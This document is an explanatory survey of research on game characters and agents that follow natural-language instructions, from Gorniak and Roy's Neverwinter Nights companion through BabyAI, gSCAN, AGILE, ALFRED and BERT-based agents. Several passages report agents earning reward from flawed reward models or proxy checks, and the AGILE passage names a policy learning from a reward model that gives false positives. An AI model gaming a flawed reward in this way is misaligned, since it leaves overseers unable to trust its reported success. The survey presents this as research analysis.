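Gorniak and Roy (2005), in *Speaking with your Sidekick*, let players use whatever words they liked. They built a puzzle in the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights* that took two characters to solve. The player had to light two fire bowls at the same time, which involved chests, keys, doors and levers. One door closed too quickly for the person who pulled its lever to get through.

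The player spoke to a companion controlled by an experimenter, who said nothing and did only what the player asked. Six sessions produced 554 segments of speech. The players knew a person was listening, so they may have spoken differently than they would to a machine.

The researchers chose 90 utterances that named an object in the game, such as "activate the lever for me", and tested whether a program could identify the object. They left out requests such as "do that again". The task was hard because the speech recognizer got about half the words wrong and "the lever" could mean any of several levers.

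Their program combined the words with a guess about the player's plan, using Bayes' rule:

P(object | words) ∝ P(words | object) × P(object).

The first term on the right measures how well the words fit an object. The second is the probability, before considering the words, that the player would want the companion to use that object next. To estimate it, the researchers wrote out by hand the sequences of events that could solve the puzzle. They used the sessions other than the one they were testing to calculate how likely each step was. The program also kept several possible versions of each word so that the plan could help correct speech recognition errors.

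In one example, a player said "Can you open the gate again" just after taking a key from the first chest. The key opened a second chest in another room, so the player probably wanted to get into that room. Based on that plan, the player could have meant the door to the room or the lever that opened it. Based on the word "gate", the player could have meant either of the puzzle's two doors. Only the door to that room fitted both the plan and the word, and the program correctly chose it.

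Using both the words and the plan, the program identified the right object in 50 of the 90 utterances, or 56 percent, compared with 27 using the words alone and 21 using the plan alone. A companion that still chose the wrong object in 40 of 90 cases would be frustrating. The method also depended on a hand-written description of the ways to solve one puzzle, so a designer would have to write a new description to use the companion in another.

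Gorniak and Roy did build a companion that opened chests and attacked monsters in response to speech. They called it robust, but their figures measure only how often the program identified the right object in recorded speech, and they give no count of orders that the companion completed. Gorniak, Orkin and Roy, in *Speech, Space and Purpose*, give "can you help me?" as an example of a request whose words reveal very little without the situation. Jeff Orkin, the second author, had designed the planner for *F.E.A.R.*

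### How developers tested these characters, and where they failed

Game developers mostly tested whether their characters were convincing or fun to play with. Van Waveren's chapter on tests reports how long the program took to prepare each map for navigation and shows pictures of the routes it found, but doesn't count how often bots carried out orders. He concluded that the bot was a fairly good opponent, and that players couldn't tell it from a human at first sight but usually could with some effort. Verweij asked people to play test rounds and give feedback, and compared the bots' strategy with one from an earlier game.

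*Quake II as a Robotic and Multi-Agent Platform* (Brown, Barnum and colleagues, 2004) describes how another group of researchers tested a *Quake II* bot that used Soar, a system for writing programs as if-then rules. They varied the bot's reaction time, aiming skill, aggressiveness and tactical knowledge, and asked judges how human each version seemed. Such ratings make sense for an opponent, but they don't show whether a character follows instructions, because a bot that ignored every order could still seem human.

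A fixed list of orders made some checks easy. A programmer could type all 17 kinds of command to a *Quake III* bot in an afternoon and watch what happened, but testing them in every situation that might arise in a match would take far longer. In Verweij's thesis, Verweij and a fellow intern argue that players need to recognize a character's strategy so they can respond to it, and that methods such as machine learning therefore suited commercial shooting games less well.

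The limited vocabulary was a fault, but van Waveren's thesis lists the orders the bot understood, and the bot's maintainers could add a template for a missing phrase. They couldn't anticipate every phrase, and each new template might affect the existing ones. A variable in a template could also match too many words. In "Grunt defend the railgun but let Hunter use it", the place variable would match everything after "the", which isn't the name of any item. Van Waveren suggested checking variables for words that shouldn't be there, as his system for replies already could.

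The programs also grew large. The Soar bot had 715 rules. The code for everything the *Quake III* bot did, from jumping over gaps to answering messages, came to nearly 50,000 lines, about a quarter of the code the game used while running.

Rules that worked separately could interfere with each other. In the bot's editing manual, Mr Elusive describes two replies, one for messages containing "allowed" and one for messages containing "not allowed". Any message with the second phrase also contains the first. If the first reply has the higher priority, the bot will answer "cheating is not allowed" with "everything is allowed". The programmer can fix this by reversing the priorities, but has to notice the overlap first.

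Sometimes the bot did something useful that van Waveren hadn't programmed. When an enemy hides behind a pillar, a good player fires explosives at both sides of it. The bot did this too, because it moved from side to side during a fight and aimed where it expected the enemy to reappear. As it moved, that place changed from one side of the pillar to the other.

On one of van Waveren's test maps, the bot has to reach an item behind a set of bars. The button that opens them is behind a second set, whose button is behind others, and each set closes four seconds after it opens. A bot with no memory could be trapped forever. It would open the last set, head straight for the item and run into the first set, then start again and find the last set closed by the time it got back. Van Waveren gave the bot a list of unfinished goals, with the newest on top. After pressing a button, the bot returns to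 the previous goal on the list, until it reaches the item.

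## Learning to translate instructions into formal actions, 2004 to 2019

Programmers had to extend the templates and grammars of the 1990s by hand. In the 2000s, researchers began to write programs that learned from examples how to translate a sentence into a command. A program that translates ordinary sentences into a formal language is called a semantic parser. The commands were still formal, so a person could read them before the character acted on them.

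Translating instructions into commands was a weak point in the systems of the time. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) describes a robot that Guido Bugmann and colleagues tested in 2004 in a tabletop model of a town centre, using spoken directions they had recorded. People who followed the directions reached the goal 83 percent of the time. When the researchers translated the directions into the robot's commands by hand, the robot reached it on 63 percent of the routes. When a program translated them, only 14 percent of the routes became commands that would have led to the goal.

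### Directions through a virtual maze

MacMahon and colleagues built three virtual mazes of corridors, with coloured or patterned floors, pictures on the walls and furniture at some junctions. Six people explored the mazes on a screen, passed a navigation test, and then typed directions between numbered positions from memory. This produced 786 texts, which 36 other people tried to follow. Excluding empty and duplicate texts, the followers reached the right place and recognized it on 69 percent of their attempts.

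The researchers also wrote a program, MARCO, to follow the same directions. MARCO doesn't learn. Its programmers supplied the grammar and the rules of meaning, as Winograd had for SHRDLU. It turns "turn to face the green hallway" into this command:

`Turn(until=(object=Path, appear=Green, side=Front, dist=0:))`

The command tells MARCO to keep turning until a green path is in front of it, at any distance from zero upwards.

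MARCO also infers steps that the directions leave out. Given "Take the blue path to the chair", it walks forward if the blue path is straight ahead and the chair is in view. If the blue path is some way off, MARCO walks there first, and if it can't see the chair, it turns to look the other way. MARCO successfully followed 61 percent of the texts with these inferences and 28 percent without them. On the texts people rated most highly, it did about as well as the human followers.

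MARCO's task was easier because it received a list of the things in view, such as an easel or a wooden floor, instead of a picture. The researchers also checked the grammatical analysis of each sentence by hand before the test, so the 61 percent doesn't reflect parsing errors.

### Inferring a plan from a path

Chen and Mooney (2011), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, used the same mazes to train a program that started with no knowledge of English. To make the training data, they split 706 of the texts into 3,236 single sentences and matched these with the movements of the people who had followed them.

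The recordings showed what a follower did but not what the sentence meant. If someone reads "go to the sofa" and walks forward twice, the sentence might mean "walk forward twice", "walk until you reach a sofa" or "walk until the floor changes". The program therefore had to guess a formal plan for each sentence before it could learn to translate.

It began with a plan that listed every movement and every landmark the follower would have seen after each one. Most of these landmarks had nothing to do with the sentence. To find the ones that did, the program gave each pairing of a word or two-word phrase *w* with a piece of a plan *g* a score:

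Score(*w*, *g*) = p(*g* | *w*) − p(*g* | not *w*).

Chen and Mooney's program scored each pairing of a word with a piece of a plan by how much more often the piece appeared when the sentence contained the word than when it didn't. Suppose a sofa appears in 80 percent of the plans for sentences containing "sofa" and in 10 percent of the others. The score is 0.7, above their chosen threshold of 0.4, so the program records "sofa" as a word for that object. A brick floor that appears equally often in both groups scores zero. The program then deleted from each plan the landmarks that no word in the sentence referred to.

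Chen and Mooney used the cleaned-up plans to train a semantic parser, and MARCO's execution program carried out the parser's plans. They trained on two mazes at a time and tested on the third. A trial counted as a success only if the agent ended in exactly the right place and, for single-sentence instructions, faced the right way.

| System | Single sentences | Complete directions |
|---|---|---|
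| Model that ignored the words | 11% | 2% |
| Parser trained on movements alone | 57% | 14% |
| Parser trained on movements and all landmarks | 22% | 3% |
| Parser trained on cleaned-up plans | 54% | 16% |
| Parser trained on plans written by people | 58% | 26% |
| MARCO | 78% | 56% |
| Human followers | not tested | 70% |

The learned parsers did much better than the model that did not use the words, so they had learned something about the language. They still did far worse than MARCO, which was written by hand for these mazes and tuned on these texts. Complete directions were hard because they averaged five sentences, and one mistake could ruin the route. If a parser got each sentence right 54 percent of the time and never recovered from an error, it would complete five in a row about 5 percent of the time. The actual figure was 16 percent, and Chen and Mooney believe landmarks helped the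 program recover from small mistakes.

The plans that listed all the landmarks always led to the right place in the training data, but they produced the worst of the trained parsers. Chen and Mooney point out that reaching the destination therefore doesn't prove that a program has understood the directions. Because the plans were readable, the researchers could compare them with plans written by people and find the unnecessary details.

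With a learned system, nobody had to write the dictionary by hand. Chen and Mooney argued that their system could easily be adapted to other languages and buildings, whereas MARCO's rules would need rewriting.

### Learning from whether a command works

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a program by trial and error rather than from the recordings of people following instructions that Chen and Mooney needed. Their program read Microsoft's help articles for Windows 2000 and tried to carry them out on a real copy of the system. It also read players' tutorials for *Crossblock*, a puzzle game in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through groups of squares.

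The program's output was a list of formal commands, such as a left-click on a named menu. "Click internet options on the tools menu" should become a left-click on "Tools" and then one on "Internet Options". The articles expressed even this simple instruction in at least six ways. At each step the program chose among about 27 possible actions on average, with probabilities given by

p(action | situation) ∝ exp(θ · φ(situation, action)).

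Here φ is a list of features, such as whether a word in the sentence resembles the label on a button, and θ is a list of weights. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. It is more likely to choose actions with higher totals. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after each attempt.

In *Crossblock*, the program could check whether it had solved the puzzle. In Windows, it was difficult to check automatically whether a computer problem was fixed, so the researchers used a rougher test of whether the program seemed to be following the article. If no word in the next sentence matched anything on the screen, the program had probably made a mistake earlier, and it received a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward was higher if the program had used more of the words and fewer actions. The test could be wrong when a word matched by chance.

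Learning from these rewards alone, the program got 65 percent of the individual Windows actions right and completed 38 percent of the articles without a mistake. With correct answers for all 70 training articles, it completed 53 percent. With answers for only 20 of them and rewards for the rest, it completed 48 percent, which was most of the improvement gained from the full set of answers.

The *Crossblock* results help show how much the text mattered. Every puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid, so a program can learn to play without reading anything. A version that read the tutorials solved 45 percent of the puzzles, while a version without the text solved 34 percent. Without this comparison, a reader could easily have credited the tutorials with the full 45 percent.

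### Advice from a game manual

Unlike a help article, which describes the steps to take, a strategy game's manual gives general advice, most of which is irrelevant at any particular moment. In *Learning to win by reading manuals in a Monte-Carlo framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) had a program use the official manual of *Civilization II* while playing against the computer opponent in Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Their longer version of the study (2014) describes the method more fully and corrects some of the results.

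On each turn the program played 500 simulated games from the current position, each 20 turns long, to estimate which actions would improve its score relative to its opponent's. For each possible action, a neural network picked the most relevant of the manual's 2,083 sentences and labelled the words that described an action or a situation. For example, if it picked a sentence about settlers irrigating land near a city, and simulated games in which settlers did this went well, the network strengthened the link between the word "irrigate" and the action. The program could then try that action sooner in the remaining simulations. It relearned these links on every turn.

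The program won 65.4 percent of full games with the manual, while the best version without it won 31.5 percent. The 2011 paper reported more than 78 percent, but a bug made Freeciv crash more often in games the program was losing, which inflated the win rates of every version.

A full game could last for days, so the researchers ran most of their comparisons over the first 100 turns and counted an unfinished game as a loss. The program won 53.7 percent of these games with the manual and 26.1 percent without it. When the researchers put the manual's words in random order, it won 40.3 percent. About half of the improvement didn't depend on the manual's sentences making sense. The scrambled version's network was as large as the full version's, which may have helped, and the program could also have learned something from individual words. The other half, about 13 percentage points, is better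 evidence that the program used the information in the manual.

The manual helped mostly at the start. A version that used it for only the first 50 turns won 53.3 percent of the games, almost as many as the full version. Branavan and colleagues explain that the manual is for beginners and covers little of the later game.

Like Sonja, this program treated text as advice rather than orders, and in this case the person giving the advice couldn't change the goal. The manual affected which actions the program tried, but the score determined what it learned from them. If a player added "never attack another city" to the manual, the program would learn to obey only if peace improved its score.

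### Teaching a computer new words

In two later systems, the user controlled both the goal and the vocabulary. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) introduced SHRDLURN, a block game named after SHRDLU. The player sees the target arrangement of blocks, but only the computer can move them. The computer isn't shown the target and starts with no vocabulary.

When the player types an instruction, the program generates possible formal actions, such as `remove(with(red))`, which removes the top block from every stack with a red block on top. It shows the player a ranked list of their results. The player scrolls to the intended result and selects it, which moves the blocks and trains the program. The player can use English, Polish or an invented language.

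The program ranked the actions with the same kind of formula as the Windows program, and early on it made a mistake that a person probably wouldn't. After learning that "remove red" meant removing red blocks, it took "remove cyan" to mean the same, because "remove" had appeared with that action before. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with these probabilities:

| Possible meaning | If the player types "remove red" | If the player types "remove cyan" |
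|---|---|---|
| Remove red blocks | 80% | 60% |
| Remove cyan blocks | 10% | 20% |
| Something else | 10% | 20% |

They corrected this by having the program account for what else the player could have typed. First it divides each number by the total for its row. A player who wanted to remove red blocks would then type "remove cyan" with a probability of 60/140, or 43 percent, while a player who wanted to remove cyan blocks would type it with a probability of 20/30, or 67 percent. Then the program rescales the "remove cyan" column to add up to 100 percent. The probability of removing red blocks falls from 60 to 24 percent, and each of the other two rises to 38 percent. The program still can't distinguish between those two, but it no longer ranks removing red blocks first.

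Wang and colleagues paid 100 people to play and collected 10,223 messages. The correction raised accuracy by 8 percent for the ten most successful players. It depends on the player using one word for one thing, which successful players tended to do. Many players also became more consistent and concise over time, so some of the improvement in communication came from people adapting to the program.

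Showing the results before moving anything gave players good control over each move, but it didn't guarantee that the program had learned the right meaning. If the leftmost stack is also the only one with a red block on top, "remove the leftmost" and "remove red" have the same result, so the program can't determine from the player's choice which one the player meant. The two instructions have different results only when the blocks are arranged differently.

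Choosing from a list also becomes impractical in a bigger world. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) calculated that there were about 10³⁶ ways to colour the small box around a single palm tree. Their system, Voxelurn, therefore let users define new phrases. It started with a small programming language for placing, moving and selecting coloured cubes, and when it couldn't interpret a phrase, it prompted the user to define it using phrases it could already interpret.

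One user defined "add palm tree" as building a brown trunk, going to its top and adding leaves. "Brown trunk height 3" meant "add brown top 3 times", which meant `repeat 3 [add brown top]` in the original language. Anyone could find out what "add palm tree" would do by following the definitions down to commands with a fixed meaning.

Voxelurn could also generalize from a definition. If a user explained "add red top times 3" as `repeat 3 [add red top]`, the program matched the colour, direction and number that appeared in both and turned them into variables, so "add blue left times 5" would also work. If a phrase had more than one possible meaning, the user had to choose one before using the phrase in a definition.

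Users could not redefine the original language. Wang and colleagues added this rule after finding that ambiguity became unmanageable once "red" could mean many different colours. All users taught the same system, so one person's careless definition could affect others. The program reduced this risk by learning whose definitions each user tended to accept.

Over three days, 70 people built 230 structures, including a deer and a scene from the film *Monsters, Inc.* Of the last 10,000 commands that users accepted, 85.9 percent used language they had taught the system. This figure covers only accepted commands, so it shows which language people preferred, not how often Voxelurn understood them at the first attempt. As in SHRDLU, a definition could only combine what the program could already do.

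### An assistant in Minecraft

*Minecraft* is a popular game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. *CraftAssist* (2019) describes a framework from Facebook's researchers for an assistant that joins a player in the game and takes requests through its chat. A neural semantic parser translates each request into an "action dictionary", a formal record with labelled entries. For "build a small red house by the lake", a simplified record might look like this:

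```
action:    BUILD
object:    house
size:      small
colour:    red
location:  near the lake
```

The record then starts a Task, a hand-written program that works out the individual steps and block placements. CraftAssist thus kept a formal step between words and actions. Other researchers were by then training policies that went straight from words to actions, an approach that *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (2020) distinguishes from semantic parsing.

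To train such parsers, *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (2019) added about 35,000 instructions written by people (roughly ten times as many sentences as Chen and Mooney had), each paired with its formal meaning. With enough examples, a parser can learn that "put up a house", "make me a house" and "I could use a house" should all produce the same record, so nobody has to write a template for each. But more examples can't give the assistant new abilities: if no programmer has written a Task for guarding, it can't guard anything, however well the parser handles the sentence.

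The formal record makes some mistakes easy to find. If the player asks for a red house and the assistant builds a blue one, a developer can check which color is in the record. If it is "blue", the parser made the mistake, and if it is "red", the error is in the Task or another part of the program.

A correct record of an instruction can still lead to the wrong action. *Neural Abstructions* (2021), a later project that used CraftAssist's software to build and destroy parts of houses, relied on a separate program to work out which blocks belonged to which object. The order to destroy something worked only for a fixed set of object types. If the program mistook part of a wall for a window, the assistant could receive a correct order to destroy the window and still knock a hole in the wall instead, and a player who checked the order beforehand would not have seen the mistake.

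## Neural agents trained on generated instructions, 2017 to 2020

From about 2017, many researchers trained one neural network to take in the screen image and the words of an instruction and output the next movement, without the kind of formal record that CraftAssist kept between words and actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes this design as common.

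Programmers no longer had to write a procedure for every action, because the network learned the movements along with the words. But when an agent picked up the wrong object, they no longer had a record showing whether it had misread the word, mistaken one object for another or walked the wrong way.

### The training objective

Most of these agents used reinforcement learning. Training searches for a policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

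J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, c).

Here c is the instruction, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and R is the reward function. E is the average over many episodes, each with its own instruction and arrangement of objects. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps counts as about 0.61.

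This reward depends on the instruction, unlike the one in the *CoastRunners* boat race, so picking up a ladder can earn a reward under one instruction and a penalty under another. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective of the same form.

Training takes so many episodes that a person can't write every instruction and judge every result, so a program does both. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues give the example "pick the pink striped ladder". The simulator places that ladder in the world with a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. Because the simulator generated both the scene and the instruction, it can reward the agent for picking the right object and penalize the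 agent for picking any of the others.

Someone still had to program what "striped" means. SHRDLU's definitions were part of the system that followed the orders, whereas the definitions here were in the simulator that calculated the rewards, and the agent had to infer them from the rewards it received.

### Learning words in a 3D room

Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind began with a room containing two objects. The agent saw the room from its own position and received one of 59 words, such as a shape, a colour or "larger". It got a reward of 1 for walking to the correct object and −1 for walking to the wrong one.

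With reinforcement learning alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of episodes. It received at most one reward per episode, which told it very little about the hundreds of frames it might have seen. The researchers therefore gave the network four auxiliary objectives, extra tasks to learn at the same time:

- predict the next frame from the current frame and the agent's action
- predict the words of the instruction from the picture
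- predict the reward from recent experience
- practise estimating future rewards on stored experience

The agent with all four learned fastest. The first two let it learn from what it saw even when it received no reward. The word predictions could also give researchers a rough idea of how the agent would describe what it saw. The published learning curves average the best five of 16 training settings, so they show that an agent could learn the words but don't establish that it usually would.

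Harder tasks also required a curriculum, a planned sequence of lessons. To fetch an object from a room identified by the colour of its floor, the agent needed four lessons with increasingly complex layouts or larger vocabularies. Only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. Another agent learned three kinds of instruction, including "pick the red object next to the green object", where swapping the colours changes the meaning. It could learn them in two rooms only after learning them in a single room.

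Agents learned new words faster when they already knew others. An agent that knew 20 shape names learned another 20 faster than one that knew only two, and an untrained agent was slowest. Much of the early training had gone into learning to see and move.

### How many demonstrations BabyAI needed

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how much teaching an agent would need from a human teacher. They built a two-dimensional grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes, in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. The agent receives a code for the contents of each square, so it doesn't have to recognize objects in a picture.

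A grammar generates the instructions. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
order:     task  |  task, then task  |  task after you task
task:      clause  |  clause and clause
clause:    go to X  |  pick up X  |  open X  |  put X next to Y
X, Y:      the/a + (colour) + door/ball/box/key + (location)
location:  on your left, on your right, in front of you, behind you
```

Only doors can be opened, and doors can't be picked up or moved. These few rules produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction. For "go to a red door", reaching any red door counts.

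In the first of the 19 levels, the agent walks to the only object in a room, which it can do without reading the instruction. The last, BossLevel, combines every skill in a maze of nine rooms. The agent may have to find a key and unlock a door that the instruction doesn't mention.

The teacher is a hand-written bot. It receives the instruction already parsed and keeps a stack of unfinished goals, much like the *Quake III* bot. The table shows how many of the bot's demonstrations an agent needed to reach a 99 percent success rate by imitation, and how many episodes it needed with reinforcement learning.

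| Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball among varied objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one object next to another in one room | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
| Go to a named object in a maze | 341,000–409,000 | 0.8–2.0 million |

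At ten seconds each, 150,000 demonstrations would take a person more than 400 hours, and the agent would have learned only to walk to things in one room. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically teach the agent.

When the bot gave new demonstrations only for missions the agent had failed, the agent learned the easiest task in the table from less than a quarter as many. Practising in one room first roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed for the maze. Practising first in a maze with a single object didn't help, perhaps because the agent didn't need to read the instruction there.

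With a million demonstrations of each level, the agent completed at least 95 percent of missions on 16 of the 19 levels and 77 percent on BossLevel. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised the BossLevel figure to 90.4 percent with small changes to the network and its input, though they trained only one agent per level. The scripted bot could produce successful demonstrations for every level, so in this small world with a known grammar, hand-written rules were still more reliable than the agent trained to imitate them.

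Volovikova and colleagues note that most research on learning to follow instructions by trial and error has used simplified worlds like these, with generated instructions.

### Familiar words in new combinations

No agent can practise 10¹⁹ instructions, so it has to generalize systematically, which means interpreting a new combination from words it already knows. Researchers test this by holding out some combinations during training. In the smallest possible example, there are two colours and two shapes:

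| | Ball | Pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | training | training |
| Red | training | test only |

During training, the agent follows "find a blue ball", "find a blue pencil" and "find a red ball". In the test it hears "find a red pencil" for the first time. The other object in the room is a blue pencil half the time and a red ball the other half, so the agent needs both "red" and "pencil" to choose correctly every time. An agent that used only the shape word would avoid the ball but guess between the pencils, scoring 75 percent. An agent that had memorized each phrase as a unit would guess every time and score 50 percent.

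Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version of this test in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. Their agent chose correctly 97 percent of the time in a 3D room and 91 percent in a flat grid, a difference that could be due to chance. They also tested verbs, and found that an agent that had learned to find many objects but to lift only some of them could lift the others almost every time.

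The agent's view of the world made a clearer difference when the task was to put objects on a bed. After practising with three objects, the agent succeeded with seven others 63 percent of the time in the 3D room and 40 percent of the time in a grid seen from above. When the researchers centred the grid view on the agent, success in the grid rose to 60 percent. They also compared an agent that could move around with a network that chose between two objects in a single still image. On new combinations, the agent scored 100 percent and the still-image network scored 80 percent. Hill and colleagues concluded that a rich, changing view helps a network learn what individual words refer to.

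Negation was much harder. The agent learned "find" with every object but "find a not x" with only some of them. Each test had two objects, one of which was forbidden. After training on negation with six objects, the agent chose correctly with new objects only 40 percent of the time, so it went to the forbidden object more often than the permitted one. Accuracy rose to 60 percent after training with 40 objects and 78 percent with 100, which is still far too low for a person who controls an agent by telling it what not to touch.

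*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider range of combinations with a benchmark called gSCAN. The network receives an instruction and a description of every square in a grid, then outputs the whole sequence of actions. An answer counts only if every action is correct. The training set has more than 300,000 examples, and each test differs from it in one way. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tried a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. This one could relate each word to each square and vice versa.

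| What is new in the test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layout | 98% | 100% |
| The phrase "yellow square", for an object previously called just "square" | 55% | 100% |
| A red square as the target | 24% | 99% |
| "Small" for a size of circle never called small before | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy square after only pulling it | 93% | 100% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
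| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

The Transformer almost completely solved the tests that depend on identifying the right object, but it failed when it had to combine movements in a new way. For a target to the south-west, it often reached the correct row or column, but never both. In tests of the word "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, it ended at the correct position 98 percent of the time but didn't move in the required way. Checking only its final position would have counted nearly all of these failures as successes.

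The gSCAN results make it doubtful that the environment fully explains good generalization. Qiu and colleagues raised the red-square score from 24 to 99 percent on the same grid by changing the network. The scoring differs too, since Hill's agent only had to reach the right one of two objects, while gSCAN requires a perfect sequence of actions. But both sets of experiments show that an agent's success with new colours and shapes is not enough to predict that it will cope with a new "not" or a new "cautiously".

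### Learning to recognize a completed instruction

All the agents so far depended on a program that specified exactly what each instruction meant. Such a program is practical to write for "go to the red ball", but harder for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which can have millions of correct results in different places and orientations. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) proposed AGILE, a method for learning the reward from examples.

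AGILE trains two networks together. The policy acts in the world. The reward model D looks at an instruction c and a state s and estimates the probability that s satisfies c. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever D(c, s) is above 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The reward model learns from pictures of correctly completed instructions, which count as positive examples, and from states the policy has reached, which count as negative ones. Training reduces this loss:

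L = −E[log D(c, s)] over the completed examples − E[log(1 − D(c, s))] over the policy's states.

As the policy improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but the reward model learns to reject them, so the policy gets worse. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the policy's states by D, discarded the top 75 percent as possible successes, and used only the remaining 25 percent as negative examples.

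The researchers tested AGILE in GridLU, a small grid world of coloured blocks named after SHRDLU. The agent succeeded 99.5 percent of the time on 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. An agent trained with the true, hand-programmed reward and an auxiliary objective reached 99.9 percent. AGILE did equally well on held-out instructions. It needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance, and with 8,000 it reached 60 percent.

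The researchers wrote no reward function for shapes such as the L and judged 200 final arrangements by eye. The agent built the correct shape 58 percent of the time. Its success rate was 92 percent when there were only four blocks, and 24 percent when four blocks of another colour could get in the way.

Because the reward model is separate from the policy, it can be reused to retrain the policy when the world changes. When the researchers made red squares impossible to move, success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 percent, even though nearly all could still be carried out another way. Training the policy further with the old reward model raised success to 69 percent without any new examples.

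The method can also fail in a new way, because the agent learns to earn reward from a model that can be wrong. Early in training, 20 to 50 percent of the reward model's positive classifications were false. Bahdanau and colleagues think these easy rewards helped the policy get started, and the model later became 99.5 percent accurate on the 990 instructions. Because AGILE's reward model evaluates single states, the method suits instructions that have a finished result, but not ongoing ones such as "guard the red door".

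### Household tasks in ALFRED

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) made the tasks longer and the scenes more realistic. The benchmark has 120 simulated rooms and tasks such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. A planning program with full knowledge of each room produced 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 actions each. People then watched videos of these demonstrations and wrote 25,743 sets of instructions for a "smart robot", each with an overall goal and individual steps.

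The agent sees the room from its own position. To use an object, it has to mark that object in the image. Some actions can't be undone. If the agent slices the only apple in a kitchen, it can no longer put a whole apple in the refrigerator.

The best of the original networks, trained to imitate the demonstrations, completed 4.0 percent of the test tasks in rooms it had been trained in and 0.4 percent in new rooms. Five people using the same actions completed 91 percent of a sample of 100 tasks in new rooms. Shridhar and colleagues also scored partial success by counting how many of a task's conditions were met. If the task was to put a hot potato slice on the counter, an agent that sliced the potato and put a slice there without heating it would meet two of four conditions. On this measure the network scored 9.4 percent in familiar rooms and 7.0 percent in new ones.

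The agent did much better on single steps when the program had already carried out the earlier ones. In familiar rooms it scored 85 percent on heating an object, but a version that received no instructions scored 87 percent. The agent was usually already holding the food near a microwave, so it could guess what to do. On finding the way to an object, it scored 51 percent with instructions and 28 percent without, which is much better evidence that the instructions affected its actions.

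ALFRED is still used, but mainly to test a different kind of agent. *OPEx* (2024) uses it to analyse agents built around large language models. *AgentSpec* (2026) reduces it to seven tasks, one of each type, and gives the agent a list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres, whereas the 2019 network had to find those objects in the picture. A score on the seven tasks therefore can't be compared with the original 0.4 percent to measure progress.

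### When people typed the instructions

Generated sentences had hidden a weakness in these agents, because people word the same request in many more ways. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, trained agents in a 3D room to put one of ten objects on a bed or a tray, using generated sentences such as "Put a mug on the tray". The researchers then showed people one object and one of the two places and asked them to request the move in their own words. The generated sentences contained 19 different words and the human ones 180. People wrote "place mug in the basket" or "Keep the cup in atub", and sometimes mistook one object for another.

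One remedy was BERT, a language encoder that other researchers had trained on a large amount of ordinary text. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Cup" and "mug" get similar numbers in similar sentences, so a policy that has learned to fetch a mug will often respond correctly to "cup". Hill and colleagues left BERT unchanged while training the rest of the agent, because further training on a few fixed sentences could have spoiled what BERT had learned from ordinary text. They also tried adding random typing errors to the training sentences.

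| Agent | Generated sentences | Synonyms for both objects | Human sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learned from scratch, whole words | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Language learned from scratch, parts of words, typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT, an extra trained layer, typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Human players | not tested | not tested | 69% |

Putting a random object in a random place would succeed 17 percent of the time. The first agent scored 99 percent on the generated sentences but did worse than random when both names changed. BERT helped most with synonyms. On human sentences, an agent with BERT alone did worse than one that had learned from scratch but practised with typing errors, so part of the problem was spelling. The best agent used both BERT and practice with typing errors.

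The agent's 70 percent success rate matches that of the human players, but the human figure comes from five people in a small number of trials. The players failed partly because some requests were unclear, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when every object could be a toy. The agents had no way to ask which toy the user meant.

BERT helped the agent follow instructions worded in new ways, but it couldn't give the agent new abilities, just as a better parser couldn't in CraftAssist. To get a wider range of words and behaviour, some researchers began recording people as they instructed each other in a shared virtual room.

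## Agents trained on people instructing each other, 2020 to 2022

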